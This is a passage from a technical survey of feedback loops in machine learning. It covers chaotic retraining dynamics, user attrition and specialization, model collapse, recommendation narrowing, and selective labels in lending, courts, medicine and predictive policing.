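The theorem concerns *Li–Yorke chaos*. A system is chaotic in this sense if it has an uncountable set of starting points such that any two runs from different points in the set repeatedly come arbitrarily close together and repeatedly move apart by more than some fixed distance.

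For a continuous update of a single number, a cycle of three is enough to prove this. At s = 18, the cycle goes from 0.18 to almost 1, then to 0.92 and back to 0.18. Its middle value splits it into a low range, from 0.18 to 0.92, and a high range, from 0.92 to the top of the cycle. The update sends one end of the low range to the top and the other to 0.18. Because the update has no jumps, it must also send points in the low range to every value in between, which covers both ranges. The ends of the high range go to 0.18 and 0.92, so the high range likewise covers the whole low range.

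So for any sequence of lows and highs without two highs in a row, there is a starting weight from which the learner follows that sequence. There are 2 such sequences of one round, 3 of two rounds, 5 of three and 8 of four, and the number keeps growing by about 62% per round. The infinite sequences include cycles of every length and uncountably many with no repeating pattern. Two non-repeating sequences can agree for longer and longer stretches and still differ again later, which produces the scrambled pairs in Li and Yorke's definition.

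Formal chaos is not the same as visible irregularity, though. Cycles of three first appear at s of about 17.9, so the run at L = 14 is not an example of one. At s = 18, the existence of a cycle of three proves chaos, yet a run that starts at 0.2 settles into that cycle and becomes predictable. The theorem guarantees only that complicated paths exist, so a typical run need not follow one.

### A correct average of wrong weights

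In every row of the table, the long-run average weight is 0.7. Chotibut, Falniowski and colleagues (2018), in *Family of chaotic maps from game theory*, proved this for every value of s. Adding up the log-odds equation over T rounds and rearranging gives

average of p − p* = (u(0) − u(T)) / (sT).

The update pushes p back whenever it gets close to 0 or 1, so u stays within a fixed range and the right-hand side shrinks as 1/T. After the first few rounds at s = 15, the average over any 100 rounds is within about 0.004 of 0.7.

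Squared errors don't cancel in this way, because overshoots in either direction increase them. In the run at L = 14, the squared error would be about 474 at the stable weight, but over the first 19 updates it swings between about 490 and 830 and averages 634. Someone who checked only the average weight would conclude that the learners had converged.

These learners don't have low regret either. In this model, their long-run average regret works out to 10(1 + 2L) times the average squared distance of p from 0.7, which is about 21 per round in this run and doesn't fall with time. The theorem on stable mixtures in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* therefore gives only a weak guarantee here, because its bound is the average regret. Ordinary regret also understates the harm, since each learner's loss would be about 160 lower per round if they all stayed at 0.7.

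Low regret does not rule out chaos. *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy* (Piliouras, Gemp and colleagues, 2026) proves that learners can behave chaotically even in very small games while their average regret falls as fast as 1/T. This holds for a strict form of regret, which measures how much better the learner could have done by replacing each action with another wherever it used that action.

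The same paper shows that traffic can be balanced on average while commuters face much longer delays than necessary. Suppose commuters choose between two identical roads where delay grows with the cube of traffic. If they adjust too fast, nearly all of them can end up on one road one day and on the other the next. Averaged over time, each road carries half the traffic and neither looks slower, but commuters' average delay approaches eight times what it would be with an even split. If delay is proportional to traffic, it approaches twice the even-split delay.

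An average can still be a useful model to deploy. If all the learners deployed their average weight and stopped updating, they would stay close to the optimum. But if they resumed updating at L = 14, any small remaining error would more than double each round.

### How much depends on the example

The direction of the response matters most for whether learners oscillate. If predictions raised the outcome instead, L would be negative. Weak self-fulfilling influence only lowers s. Once its total strength exceeds 1, s is negative, and p moves to 0 or 1 and stays there. The learners then rely on a single feature but don't oscillate.

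Chaos also needs some asymmetry. If both features had the same variance in the simulation, p* would be 0.5. Chotibut and colleagues proved in a 2018 paper that the weight then either converges or alternates between two values, however large s is. Piliouras and Yu's theorem as stated doesn't exclude this case, though a lemma in their proof does.

The simulation is rather artificial. Its features are unrelated to the outcome until the learners use them. If the learners could all give both features zero weight, their squared error would be 1 instead of 474, but the weights must add up to 1.

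A different update rule can remove the chaos but leave the oscillations. If the learners take ordinary gradient steps and clip the weights to the range from 0 to 1, p alternates between 0 and 1 at η = 0.05 and L = 14. Its average is 0.5, so the earlier average of 0.7 also depended on the update rule. This update rule can't produce chaos because a higher weight never leads to a higher next weight.

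Ordinary gradient steps can still become chaotic when the costs are curved. Piliouras and colleagues give an example with two unequal roads. The traffic never reaches either limit, so the chaos doesn't come from cutting off weights. *The emergence of chaos in population game dynamics induced by comparisons* (2024) extends the result to people who switch after comparing options. *On the discrete-time origins of the replicator dynamics* (Falniowski and Mertikopoulos, 2025) compares three update rules that become identical as their steps shrink to zero. At ordinary step sizes the rules can behave very differently, so evidence that one is stable doesn't establish that a similar one is.

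Forgetting can prevent chaos but make oscillation easier to trigger. Exponentiated gradient has a long memory because its log-odds accumulate every past gradient. *Memory loss can prevent chaos in games dynamics* (Bielawski, Chotibut and colleagues, 2023) studies commuters who discount the past. In the two-feature loop, a learner that remembered only the latest round would set u to −s(p − 0.7). The higher the weight in one round, the lower it would be in the next, which rules out chaos. But the swings would begin at s of about 4.2 instead of 9.5.

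### Learners that start out different

Piliouras and Yu's proof assumes that all learners start with the same weights. This assumption is fragile in the two-player version of the road game from the 2018 paper by Chotibut and colleagues. Each player reacts only to the other's choice, so any difference between them grows. Unless they start with the same weights, they end up on different roads and stay there.

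Prediction works the other way, because each learner also corrects its own error. Subtracting one learner's update from another's gives

new gap in log-odds = old gap − 20η × (gap in p).

At η = 0.05, this gap shrinks every round, by up to a quarter. In the run at L = 14, a small gap halves about every four or five rounds. Learners that start apart therefore end up moving together, but their shared motion remains chaotic.

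This argument assumes equal learning rates. Bielawski, Chotibut and colleagues (2025), in *Heterogeneity, reinforcement learning, and chaos in population games*, let both starting points and learning rates differ in a large population choosing between two options. They still prove that chaos occurs when people adapt fast enough and the options have different costs. The population's average behaviour converges to its equilibrium value, though one person's average may not. Everyone's costs are higher than at equilibrium, but in some of their simulations costs are lower on chaotic paths than in regular cycles.

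### Smaller steps and growing populations

For any fixed set of learners, small enough learning rates prevent oscillation and chaos. Piliouras and Yu prove convergence for any number of features and for learners with different rates and starting points, under mild conditions on the stable weights. Their theorem doesn't specify how small the rates must be. In the two-feature loop, the limit on η is about 0.48/(1 + L), at least for starting points near the stable weight.

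Adding learners can push the loop past this limit even if no learner changes how it learns. Suppose each learner has an influence of 0.5 and a learning rate of 0.05. With 17 learners, s is 9.5 and the loop barely converges. An eighteenth raises s to 10 and starts a permanent oscillation, and with 28 the loop reaches the chaotic setting of L = 14. Before the eighteenth joined, a learner could have told from its own records that the limit was close only by noticing how slowly errors were dying out.

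Decreasing steps eventually bring a fixed group back below the limit, but this can take many rounds. If η is 1/√t in round t, then at L = 14 the stable weight becomes attracting only after about 1,000 rounds. If 1 + L were ten times as large, it would take about 100,000. Chotibut and colleagues (2019) point out that a population growing in proportion to √t would cancel the shrinking steps and stay chaotic forever. *Chaos persists in large-scale multi-agent learning despite adaptive learning rates* (Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, Metaxas and colleagues, 2023) proves that chaos can also persist in large populations whose learning rates adapt.

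Piliouras and colleagues argue that choosing a stable learning rate requires knowledge that independent learners don't have, such as the size of the population and how steeply costs rise. This is convincing for the rate that converges fastest, which is about half the stability limit in the two-feature loop. But stability alone requires only an upper bound on total influence, and a learner that guesses this bound too high just learns more slowly. A cautious learner still can't stabilise the loop on its own if the others keep their rates high.

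Nobody has shown chaos of this kind among deployed predictive models. The nearest evidence that Chotibut and colleagues cite comes from simulations of 20 mobile devices choosing among three wireless networks. Standard learning algorithms failed to settle in these simulations and did worse than simple greedy choices, but slow convergence, rather than chaos, could explain both results.

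## When does retraining reinforce its own errors?

Retraining can settle on a model that serves some people badly, and each new batch of data then seems to confirm that the model is right. This error is harder to notice than oscillation. It can arise because badly served users leave, users sort themselves among competing services, a model's output enters its own training data, or recommendations limit what people can click on. Errors can also persist because a lender never sees how rejected applicants would have repaid, a problem that needs separate treatment.

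### Users who leave

Speech recognisers make more errors on minority accents. Speakers with these accents supply little of the training data, so training to minimise average loss gives their errors little weight. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, call this combination of low average loss and high loss for a small group *representation disparity*. If those speakers give up on the product, the next model is trained on even less data from them.

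Let N_k(t) be the number of users from group k in round t, and R_k(t) their average loss. The paper's retention equation is

N_k(t+1) = stay(R_k(t)) × N_k(t) + J_k,

where stay(R) is the share of users who remain after an average loss of R, and J_k is the number of new users who join from group k each round. The learner fits a single model to all current users.

Even two groups that start out equally large and equally well served can drift apart. Suppose group A grows by a small fraction x while group B shrinks by the same fraction. Retraining shifts the model towards A and lowers A's loss by gx, where g measures how much a group gains from being larger. If retention falls by s′ per unit of loss, A keeps an extra s′gx of its users. A share s of the original imbalance also carries over, because that share of users stays anyway. Each round therefore multiplies the imbalance by

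s + s′g,

and the equal split is unstable if this exceeds 1. Hashimoto and colleagues prove a general version for any number of groups.

In one of their examples, everyone in group A has the value 1, everyone in group B has the value −1, and the model is a single number θ. The loss is the squared distance from θ, and a share exp(−R) of users stays. At θ = 0 both groups have a loss of 1 and 37% of users stay. Here s and s′ are both 0.37 and g is 2, so the multiplier is 1.10. With 100 new users per group in each round and a small head start for A:

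| Round | Users in A | Users in B | A's loss | B's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 170 | 150 | 0.88 | 1.13 |
| 10 | 191 | 137 | 0.70 | 1.36 |
| 20 | 273 | 119 | 0.37 | 1.94 |
| 30 | 556 | 107 | 0.10 | 2.81 |

Over these 30 rounds, the average loss across all users falls from 1.00 to 0.54, so a company that tracked only the average would see steady improvement. Group B never disappears, because new users keep joining, but its size approaches 102. By then, almost everyone in B leaves after one round.

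More loyal users wouldn't necessarily prevent this. If the share who stay is exp(−R/2), the multiplier rises to 1.21, because more of the imbalance carries over. It falls to 0.68 if the share is exp(−2R), because hardly anyone stays and the equal numbers of new users restore the balance. With absolute instead of squared error, the equal split is unstable for any retention rule, because the best model jumps to the larger group's value as soon as one group is larger.

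### Training for the worst case

The obvious remedy is to minimise the loss of the worst-off group, but a company often doesn't know which group each user belongs to. Hashimoto and colleagues instead minimise the highest average loss that any moderate reweighting of the data could produce. If every group makes up at least some known share of users, the learner can allow enough reweighting to cover each group, and the result is an upper bound on every group's loss. In practice, training minimises the average of

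(the amount by which a user's loss exceeds a threshold)²,

so users below the threshold count for nothing and those far above it count heavily.

In the two-group example, this method chooses θ = 0 whatever the group sizes, and the imbalance shrinks to 37% of its previous size each round. But when one model can't suit both groups, treating them equally can leave the service with fewer users. Here, each group's loss stays at 1, and the service settles at about 316 users, compared with 663 after 30 rounds of ordinary training.

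The method also treats corrupted records with high loss as if they were a neglected minority. Hashimoto and colleagues consider it unsuitable for high-stakes decisions such as loans or admissions, because the groups it protects may not be the ones that have suffered discrimination.

In a simulated classification task, two groups started with the same size and accuracy. Under ordinary training, chance differences grew, and in most runs one group rapidly lost accuracy after about 300 rounds. Worst-case training kept accuracy at around 80%.

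In a second test, a thousand online workers retyped tweets using an autocomplete system, then said whether they would keep using it. The tweets came from corpora of African-American English and Standard American English. For the African-American English tweets, the minority in the simulation, worst-case training raised the median retention rate from 0.7 to 0.85 and median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5. The researchers collected real answers from the workers but simulated the retraining loop from them, so nobody actually left the service. They also assigned the tweets without regard to how the workers themselves wrote.

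People's reasons for staying also vary by service. *Group Retention when Using Machine Learning in Sequential Decision Making* (2019) notes that users of speaker verification may stay if the system recognises them, whereas loan applicants may stay if they are approved. A lender could therefore predict a group's defaults accurately and still lose that group by rejecting most of its members.

### Users who choose another service

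Badly served users may switch to a competitor instead of giving up. In the two-group example, a second service could set its model to −1 and serve group B without error, while the first served group A.

In *Emergent specialization from participation dynamics and multi-learner retraining*, Dean, Curmei and colleagues (2022) prove that this kind of sorting never raises the *total loss*, the average loss that people experience from the services they use. Total loss falls or stays the same both when people move to services that suit them better and when services retrain on their current users, so repeating these steps can't drive it up. A particular group's loss may still rise along the way.

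Under mild conditions, each group ends up using a single service, except in fragile cases where several services are ideal for the same group. A split between two services is usually unstable because the service with slightly more of the group's members fits them better and attracts the rest.

Sorting helps most when groups need different models and there are enough services for each group to have its own. With fewer services, sorting can get stuck in a poor arrangement. Suppose two services serve three groups, which make up 45%, 45% and 10% of the population and whose ideal models are 0, 1 and 5 respectively. Loss is squared distance.

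| Who shares a service | Models | Total loss | Loss of the 10% group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups at 0 and 1 | 0.5 and 5 | 0.23 | 0 |
| Groups at 1 and 5 | 0 and 1.73 | 1.31 | 10.7 |

Both arrangements are stable because no group would gain by switching. Which one arises depends on where the services start. Finding the best arrangement is a version of a clustering problem for which no fast general method is known.

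A new service can always reduce total loss if it starts as a copy of an existing one whose users aren't all ideally served. But in simulations where services split this way, some groups ended up worse off. Dean and colleagues also simulated sorting with commuting data from the 2018 census in California and an assumed rule for how groups switch services. Six racial groups, the smallest with 1.2% of the population, spread over three services until each group used only one.

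In *Dynamics of Learning under User Choice*, Narang, Dean and colleagues (2026) ask how well each service's model would perform for the whole population, including people who use its rivals. In their model, a user picks a habitual favourite with probability τ and otherwise picks the service with the lowest loss. They prove that if τ is at least ½, a service can end up with a model that is perfect for its own users and arbitrarily bad for everyone else, even if a single model could serve everyone well. They call this the *overspecialization trap*. The service never gets data from outsiders, so it can't learn to serve them, and they stay away because it serves them badly.

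This is compatible with Dean and colleagues' result, because total loss counts only the service each person uses. People who are happy with their current service lose nothing even if a rival would serve them badly. The trap matters more if their service closes, raises its price or merges with another.

A service can avoid reinforcing its own errors by querying its rivals. It collects typical user profiles from the whole population, records what rival models predict for them, and adds those predictions to its training data. In a simulation that used employment records of 38,221 people in Alabama, this raised one service's accuracy on the whole population from about 60% to 78%, within about one percentage point of the accuracy of a model trained on everyone. In a separate test, about 50 queries produced most of the gain.

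The method works only if the rivals' answers are good. The service must know of a market leader, have mostly competent rivals, or know which rival each type of user prefers. Narang and colleagues also tested making the queries only once, at the start. They warn that services that keep learning from one another could become unstable in a way that resembles model collapse.

### When model output becomes training data

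People use models to tag photos and write text, then post the results online, where developers collect them to train new models. Taori and Hashimoto (2022), in *Data Feedback Loops*, report that Google researchers began watermarking machine translations because they worried about training on them.

Suppose a dataset has twice as many photos of nurses as of doctors, and some photos of women in hospitals don't show which job the woman has. A model is most accurate if it labels every unclear photo "nurse", which is right two-thirds of the time. But if those labels enter the next dataset, it will contain too many nurses. A model that instead labeled a random two-thirds of the unclear photos "nurse" and the rest "doctor" would preserve the original balance, but it would be right only 56% of the time.

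Taori and Hashimoto turn this into a bound. Let δ be the most that training can add to the bias already in its data, and let q be the share of new data that models label. If the data have an excess bias of x, the model's bias is at most x + δ. Human labels have no excess bias, so the new data have an excess of at most q(x + δ). In the long run x is at most q(x + δ), and solving for the model's bias gives

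x + δ ≤ δ/(1 − q).

Bias can therefore reach twice δ if models label half of the new data, and five times δ if they label 80%. Without any new human labels, the bound no longer limits the bias.

Their experiments used real datasets and simulated the feedback:

| Task | What they tracked | Start | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling activities in photos | Share of people labelled female, where the true share was about 70% | 90% | 97% after 16 rounds |
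| Text by nucleus sampling | Quotation marks per passage | 0.4 | 0.6 after 13 rounds |
| Text by beam search | Quotation marks per passage | 2.5 | 5.7 after 13 rounds |

*Nucleus sampling* draws each word at random from the more likely options, while *beam search* looks for the most probable whole passage. Models labelled 80% of the new data in all three cases. In activities where most people were men, the bias grew in the opposite direction. In a simpler task where half the images were of dogs, the share labelled as dogs rose by only 0.8 percentage points over 90 rounds, even though the model always chose its top label. Image classifiers that fit their training data perfectly can behave much like samplers when they are uncertain. Deliberately overfitting the language model had a similar effect and reduced the final count of quotation marks under beam search from 5.7 to 0.8.

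### Model collapse

Random sampling prevents systematic bias, but it still loses information. A word with a frequency of one in a thousand has a 37% chance of not appearing in a sample of a thousand words. If the next model learns only from that sample, the word is lost permanently. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) calls this degeneration *model collapse*. Rare cases disappear early, and later the output has little variety and hardly resembles the original data.

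If each generation fits a bell curve to a fixed number of samples from the previous generation's curve, the variance provably shrinks to zero over time. This happens even though each estimate of the variance is correct on average, because the errors multiply from one generation to the next. For example, a 50% fall followed by a 50% rise leaves only 75% of the original variance. The process can be very slow. With 100 samples per generation, the typical variance halves about every 69 generations, and with a million samples it halves about every 690,000.

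In the paper's experiment with a small language model, each generation trained on text from the previous one, and performance declined much sooner, within a few generations. The decline was minor when 10% of the original data remained in each round, though that version also trained for twice as long. Sampling error was probably not the only cause, because the experiment generated text by beam search, which had amplified repetition in Taori and Hashimoto's tests.

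These results assume that new output replaces most or all of the older data. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, study what happens if the original data stay in the training set and each model's output is added to them. For linear regression, they calculate the error exactly. If each generation trains only on the last one's output, it adds the same amount of error every time, so the total grows in proportion to n, the number of generations. If the data accumulate, the i-th batch makes up only 1/i of the training set and adds 1/i² as much squared error. The total is

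1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²,

which never exceeds 1.65 times the first model's error.

| Training data | Error after 10 generations | After 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Latest output only | 10 | 100 |
| Latest output only, but a larger batch each time | about 2.9 | about 5.2 |
| All data so far | 1.55 | 1.63 |

The middle row uses as much data as the last, so more data alone doesn't explain the benefit. Accumulation limits the damage but doesn't repair it. In Hardt's analysis of a growing pool, the error eventually disappears because fresh human text arrives every round.

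Gerstgrasser and colleagues found the same contrast when they trained language models with up to 125 million parameters on short children's stories. Test error rose when new output replaced the old data, and stayed level or fell when new output was added to it. A model that generates molecular structures behaved similarly. In a model that generates faces, though, error still rose slowly with accumulated data, and details such as glasses disappeared. Average error can therefore stay bounded while a model loses rare features, a loss that Shumailov and colleagues call early collapse. Researchers disagree partly because they use "model collapse" to mean different things.

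More recent work mostly supports the view that collapse is avoidable. *What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?* (2025) reports that many studies find bounded error when developers keep the original data and add generated data to it. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites a theoretical result for more general models that still requires a non-negligible share of real data, whereas in the regression example that share can shrink towards zero. According to *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (2026), later analyses find that severe collapse depends on strong assumptions and that collapse may be milder in realistic training. Few studies examine the long-term effects of many models training on one another's output.

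### Recommendations that narrow what people see

Recommendations can become narrower even if people's tastes never change. Suppose a reader clicks on 60% of the science stories and 40% of the sports stories that a news site shows. The site starts with equal numbers of each, and after every round it sets the next mix to match the reader's clicks. From the second round on, science stories get more clicks partly because the site shows more of them. Each update multiplies the ratio of science to sports stories by 1.5, so science grows from 50% of the mix to 60%, 69% and 77%, and reaches 98% after ten rounds.

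The site could avoid this by dividing clicks by the number of stories shown. It would then estimate the same 60% and 40% every round and could keep the mix at 60% science. A site that always showed the more popular topic would still drop sports immediately. Taori and Hashimoto mention recommendations in proportion to a user's interests as a possible remedy. They also cite research in which recommenders that optimise only for accuracy crowd out minority users, who then leave, as in Hashimoto and colleagues' model.

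It is much less clear that narrower recommendations change people's opinions. In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (PNAS), Liu and colleagues (2025) ran four experiments with nearly 9,000 people on a site resembling YouTube. They made the recommendations of real videos more balanced or more politically slanted, and this had limited effects on participants' views about policy.

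The news-site example is consistent with this finding, because the reader's mix of stories narrows while their tastes stay fixed. The experiments weaken the claim that slanted recommendations quickly polarise people, who then choose even more slanted videos, but they don't show what happens over months of use. That depends on how long small effects last. If recommendations moved an opinion by 0.01 points a week and the changes persisted, they would add up to about half a point in a year. If half of the accumulated change faded each week, the total would never exceed 0.02 points. A short experiment could find the same small effect in both cases, so measuring long-term influence requires following people after the recommendations change. Whether a recommender could learn to shift preferences because doing so earns more clicks is a separate question.

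## What happens when decisions determine which outcomes are seen?

A lender never finds out whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. Repayment is therefore a *selective label*, an outcome recorded only for cases that received a certain decision. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists examples from diagnostic testing, child welfare, hiring, policing and financial auditing.

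Selective labels make a lender's data depend on its rule even if applicants never react to it. Kilbertus, Gomez-Rodriguez and colleagues (2019), in *Fair Decisions Despite Imperfect Predictions*, describe the records this way:

share of records with features x and outcome y ∝ how common x is × chance of approval given x × chance of y given x.

A new lending rule changes only applicants' chance of approval. If that chance is zero for some applicants, they no longer appear in the records, although they still apply and would still repay at the same rate. When users leave a service, by contrast, the population itself changes.

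Some decisions both hide outcomes and change them. *When Predictions Shape Reality* gives the example of doctors who withdraw life-saving treatment because a model predicts the patient will probably die. The patient's death then seems to confirm the prediction, and nobody learns whether treatment would have worked. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) treats the effect of decisions on outcomes and the gaps that decisions leave in the records as separate problems.

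### A rejection that nothing corrects

Suppose a type of applicant repays 70% of the time and the lender breaks even at 60%. The lender doesn't know the 70%, so it makes five trial loans and continues only if at least three borrowers repay. The chance of two or fewer repayments is

0.3⁵ + 5 × 0.7 × 0.3⁴ + 10 × 0.7² × 0.3³ ≈ 0.16.

The lender therefore has a 16% chance of permanently rejecting a profitable type. Every later retraining uses the same five records for this type and leads to the same rejection, so the rule is performatively stable.

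The lender can correct a mistaken approval because lending produces more repayment records. A type of borrower that repays only 50% of the time has an even chance of passing the trial, but as the lender collects more records, the observed repayment rate approaches 50% and the lender stops lending to that type.

Checking more often makes mistaken rejections more likely. Suppose the lender recalculates a type's repayment rate after every loan from the fifth onwards, and permanently stops lending to that type if the rate ever drops below 60%. It then has about a 51% chance of eventually rejecting the 70% type, because every new loan is another chance to stop. Even after this mistake, its records on the loans it still makes may look excellent.

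A model that generalises from approved applicants to rejected ones may not solve the problem. Kilbertus and colleagues simulated a bank that knows applicants' FICO scores but not how repayment varies with the score. The bank needs 70% of its loans repaid. It first lends only to applicants above some cutoff score, then fits a logistic model to the outcomes and lends according to that model. If the first cutoff was 650 or higher, the model predicted repayment poorly at lower scores, so the resulting rule was nearly worthless however many loans the bank had observed. Lower first cutoffs could lead to nearly optimal rules.

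The same paper proves that if a bank starts with too strict a rule and its updates never approve anyone the previous rule rejected, it never reaches the best rule. Some common learning methods update this way whenever they fit their training data without error, because they change only in response to errors.

### Evaluating a model on someone else's decisions

A court that wants to compare a risk model with its judges has a similar problem, because it can't tell whether a detained defendant would have missed a court date. In *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017), Lakkaraju and colleagues developed a method called *contraction*, which uses the fact that some judges release more people than others.

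Suppose two judges each see 100 similar defendants. The lenient judge releases 90, of whom 18 miss court, and the strict judge releases 70, of whom 11 do. We can test a model at the strict judge's release rate by taking the 90 people the lenient judge released and hypothetically detaining the 20 with the highest predicted risk. The court already knows which of the 90 missed court. If 10 of those 20 did, the other 70 include 8 who did, 3 fewer than under the strict judge.

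The method can't test a release rate above the most lenient judge's. It also tests the model together with that judge, who had already detained 10 people, perhaps because of something in their behaviour that the records omit. The result applies to the model alone only if the model would also have detained those 10.

In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) studied about 758,000 defendants in New York City. They trained a model on released defendants to predict who would fail to appear in court. Judges released almost half of the 1% of defendants with the highest predicted risk, and 56% of those released failed to appear. In a simulation, following the model's ranking cut failures to appear by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% without increasing failures to appear.

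That simulation releases some people whom the judges jailed, so it has to estimate how they would have behaved from released people with similar records. If judges jailed them for good reasons that the records omit, the estimated gains are too large. The study therefore also used contraction, which only adds detentions. Contraction requires that lenient and strict judges see similar defendants, including in traits that nobody recorded. This is plausible where courts assign cases more or less at random.

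More recent work shows how much depends on such assumptions. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) considers judges who see information the algorithm lacks, in which case the data establish only a range for the algorithm's performance. Narrowing that range to a single figure requires two assumptions: that chance alone decides which of two cases with the same recorded features has a known outcome, and that every kind of case has some chance of having a known outcome. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, a PNAS commentary by D'Amour (2025), describes new methods that Ben-Michael and colleagues developed and demonstrated on real criminal justice data. These methods give common heuristics a firmer statistical basis.

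Medical researchers have known this problem as *verification bias* since at least 1983, according to *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026), which studies the prediction of acute coronary syndrome from heart tracings. For example, suppose a model flags 60 of 100 patients who have a disease. If doctors order the definitive test for 90% of flagged patients and 10% of the others, the records will contain 58 confirmed cases, of which the model flagged 54. The model will appear to catch 93% of cases, although it catches only 60%.

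Standard corrections give more weight to kinds of cases that are rare in the records, but they can't supply a kind that is missing altogether. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, argue that such corrections often fail even if the records contain everything the experts knew. De-Arteaga and her colleagues propose using the experts' agreement to fill in missing outcomes where the experts consistently make the same decision. This helps if the experts are right, but if they share a prejudice, the model learns it from the filled-in outcomes.

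*Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) studies neurological patients for whom treatment decisions determine whether doctors ever observe a recovery outcome. It applies standard measures to patients with known outcomes and, separately, uses expert judgements of what would have happened as an imperfect standard for the rest.

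### Why police patrols concentrate

A wrong estimate can stay unchanged in lending, but in policing it can grow, because police patrol more where they have found more crime. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models this with an urn of coloured balls, with one colour for each of the two areas an officer covers. Every morning the officer draws a ball, puts it back and patrols the area of that colour. If the officer discovers a crime there, another ball of that colour goes into the urn.

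The long-run split of patrols can be uneven even when both areas have the same crime rate. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, the share of patrols that goes to the first area is equally likely to settle anywhere between 0% and 100%. If it starts with ten of each, the share will probably settle between 29% and 71%.

If the crime rates are 10% and 11%, the second area eventually gets every patrol. Let n₁ and n₂ be the numbers of balls, and λ₁ and λ₂ the crime rates. The next ball to enter the urn belongs to the first area with probability

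n₁λ₁ / (n₁λ₁ + n₂λ₂),

whereas the correct share is λ₁/(λ₁ + λ₂). The urn counts discoveries without dividing by patrols, like a news site that counts clicks without dividing by how often it showed each story.

This result concerns the very long run. In the 10% and 11% example, the ratio n₁/n₂ falls in proportion to n₂ to the power −1/11, so n₂ must grow about 2,000-fold for the ratio to halve. Starting from ten balls of each colour, that would typically take almost 800 years of daily patrols. Over any realistic period, early luck matters more than the difference in crime. Patrols concentrate much faster if the system discards old incidents, because the urn stays small and each new ball changes the proportions more.

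Ensign and colleagues also ran the urn with data from Oakland, giving each ball a 1% chance of being removed each day. The two areas with the most recorded incidents started with 609 and 379 balls. Estimates of drug use implied that the first should get 56.7% of patrols, but over 1,000 simulated days its share moved towards 100%. Recorded incidents were a very poor measure of drug use. A third area, chosen at random, had only 7 recorded incidents, though its estimated drug use was almost two-thirds of the first area's.

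Reports from residents help, because residents can report incidents whether or not an officer is there. If the system gives reports and discoveries equal weight, the paper's formula puts the first area's share at about 60%, close to the correct 56.7%. This assumes that residents everywhere report crime at its true rate, which the authors doubt.

The repair is to discard some discoveries. If an officer goes to the first area with probability p, the system keeps a discovery there with probability 1 − p and a discovery in the second area with probability p. The chances of adding a ball are then

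p × λ₁ × (1 − p) for the first area and (1 − p) × λ₂ × p for the second.

The patrol probabilities cancel in the ratio, leaving λ₁/λ₂. Alternatively, the system can keep every discovery and weight it by one over the probability of sending the patrol that made it.

Ensign and colleagues tested the repair on PredPol, a commercial policing system, by filtering its input data without changing its internal workings. In 300 simulated one-year runs, the unrepaired predictions varied wildly, while the repaired ones were still noisy but stayed around the correct ratio. The repair works only if every area has some chance of a patrol. If officers always go wherever the prediction is highest, the other areas produce no discoveries to reweight.

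### Approving a few cases that look bad

In the problem known as *apple tasting*, a learner has to taste an apple to find out whether it is good. Eating a bad apple and discarding a good one both count as mistakes, but only the first is noticeable. Raman, Subedi and colleagues (2023), in *Apple Tasting*, restate the classic result by Helmbold, Littlestone and Long. Suppose a learner that saw every outcome would make at most M₊ mistaken approvals and M₋ mistaken rejections. A randomised version that sees outcomes only after approvals makes at most

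M₊ + 2√(TM₋)

mistakes on average over T cases.

The square root comes from a trade-off in how often the learner approves cases it would otherwise reject. If it approves each such case with a small probability q, it detects a mistaken rejection only after making it about 1/q times, so it makes up to M₋/q of these mistakes in total. The extra approvals add at most qT mistakes. The sum is smallest at q = √(M₋/T), where it equals 2√(TM₋). With 10,000 cases and M₊ = M₋ = 4, the learner approves 2% of the cases it would have rejected and makes at most 404 mistakes, compared with at most 8 under full information.

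Raman and colleagues extend the analysis to noisy outcomes, where no rule is always right. Let L be the number of mistakes an opponent can force on the best learner when it sees every outcome and some rule is always right. When outcomes are noisy and the learner sees them only after approvals, the lowest achievable regret is between √(LT/8) and 3√(LT log T).

If some rule is always right, the number of mistakes can stay bounded, grow as √T or grow in proportion to T. Suppose there are unlimited types of applicant and exactly one of them defaults. A lender that approves everyone until the first default makes only one mistake. If instead exactly one type repays, mistakes grow as √T, because the lender has to search for that type among types that default.

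A learner that chooses the order of its cases can make far fewer mistakes. In *Self-Directed Apple Tasting*, Devale, Phillips and Ramaswami (2026) use the example of a company deciding which job applicant to interview next. Suppose every applicant above some unknown test score is suitable and nobody below it is. If applicants arrive in the worst possible order and scores can take any value, the number of mistakes can grow in proportion to the number of applicants. A company that starts with the highest score and works downwards makes one mistake, when it interviews the first unsuitable applicant. Devale and colleagues prove that, when the learner chooses the order, the number of mistakes can stay bounded, or it can grow no faster than the logarithm of the number of cases, roughly as its square root, or in proportion to it. Choosing the order doesn't help much if only one type of applicant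 is suitable and nothing indicates which.

Lenders can randomise their approvals. Kilbertus and colleagues call a policy *exploring* if every kind of applicant has some chance of approval. The lender can then weight each outcome by one over the applicant's chance of approval, so that the weighted outcomes represent all applicants on average. If it approves a type of applicant 5% of the time, each of those loans counts 20 times, so estimates for that type can be very noisy.

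One test of exploring policies simulated decisions about whether to release defendants, using records from Broward County, Florida, that show who was rearrested within two years. A fixed cutoff did slightly better at first, but the exploring policies soon overtook it. After about 100 of the 200 rounds, their average benefit since the start was also higher, even with the losses from exploring included. They also released white and non-white defendants at more similar rates than the cutoff did. The simulation treated the records as the complete truth, although earlier decisions had probably kept some outcomes out of them.

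*Efficient causal decision making with one-sided feedback* aims to extract more information from each observed outcome. Under mild conditions, its estimators achieve the best possible precision in large samples.

### How long to keep trying

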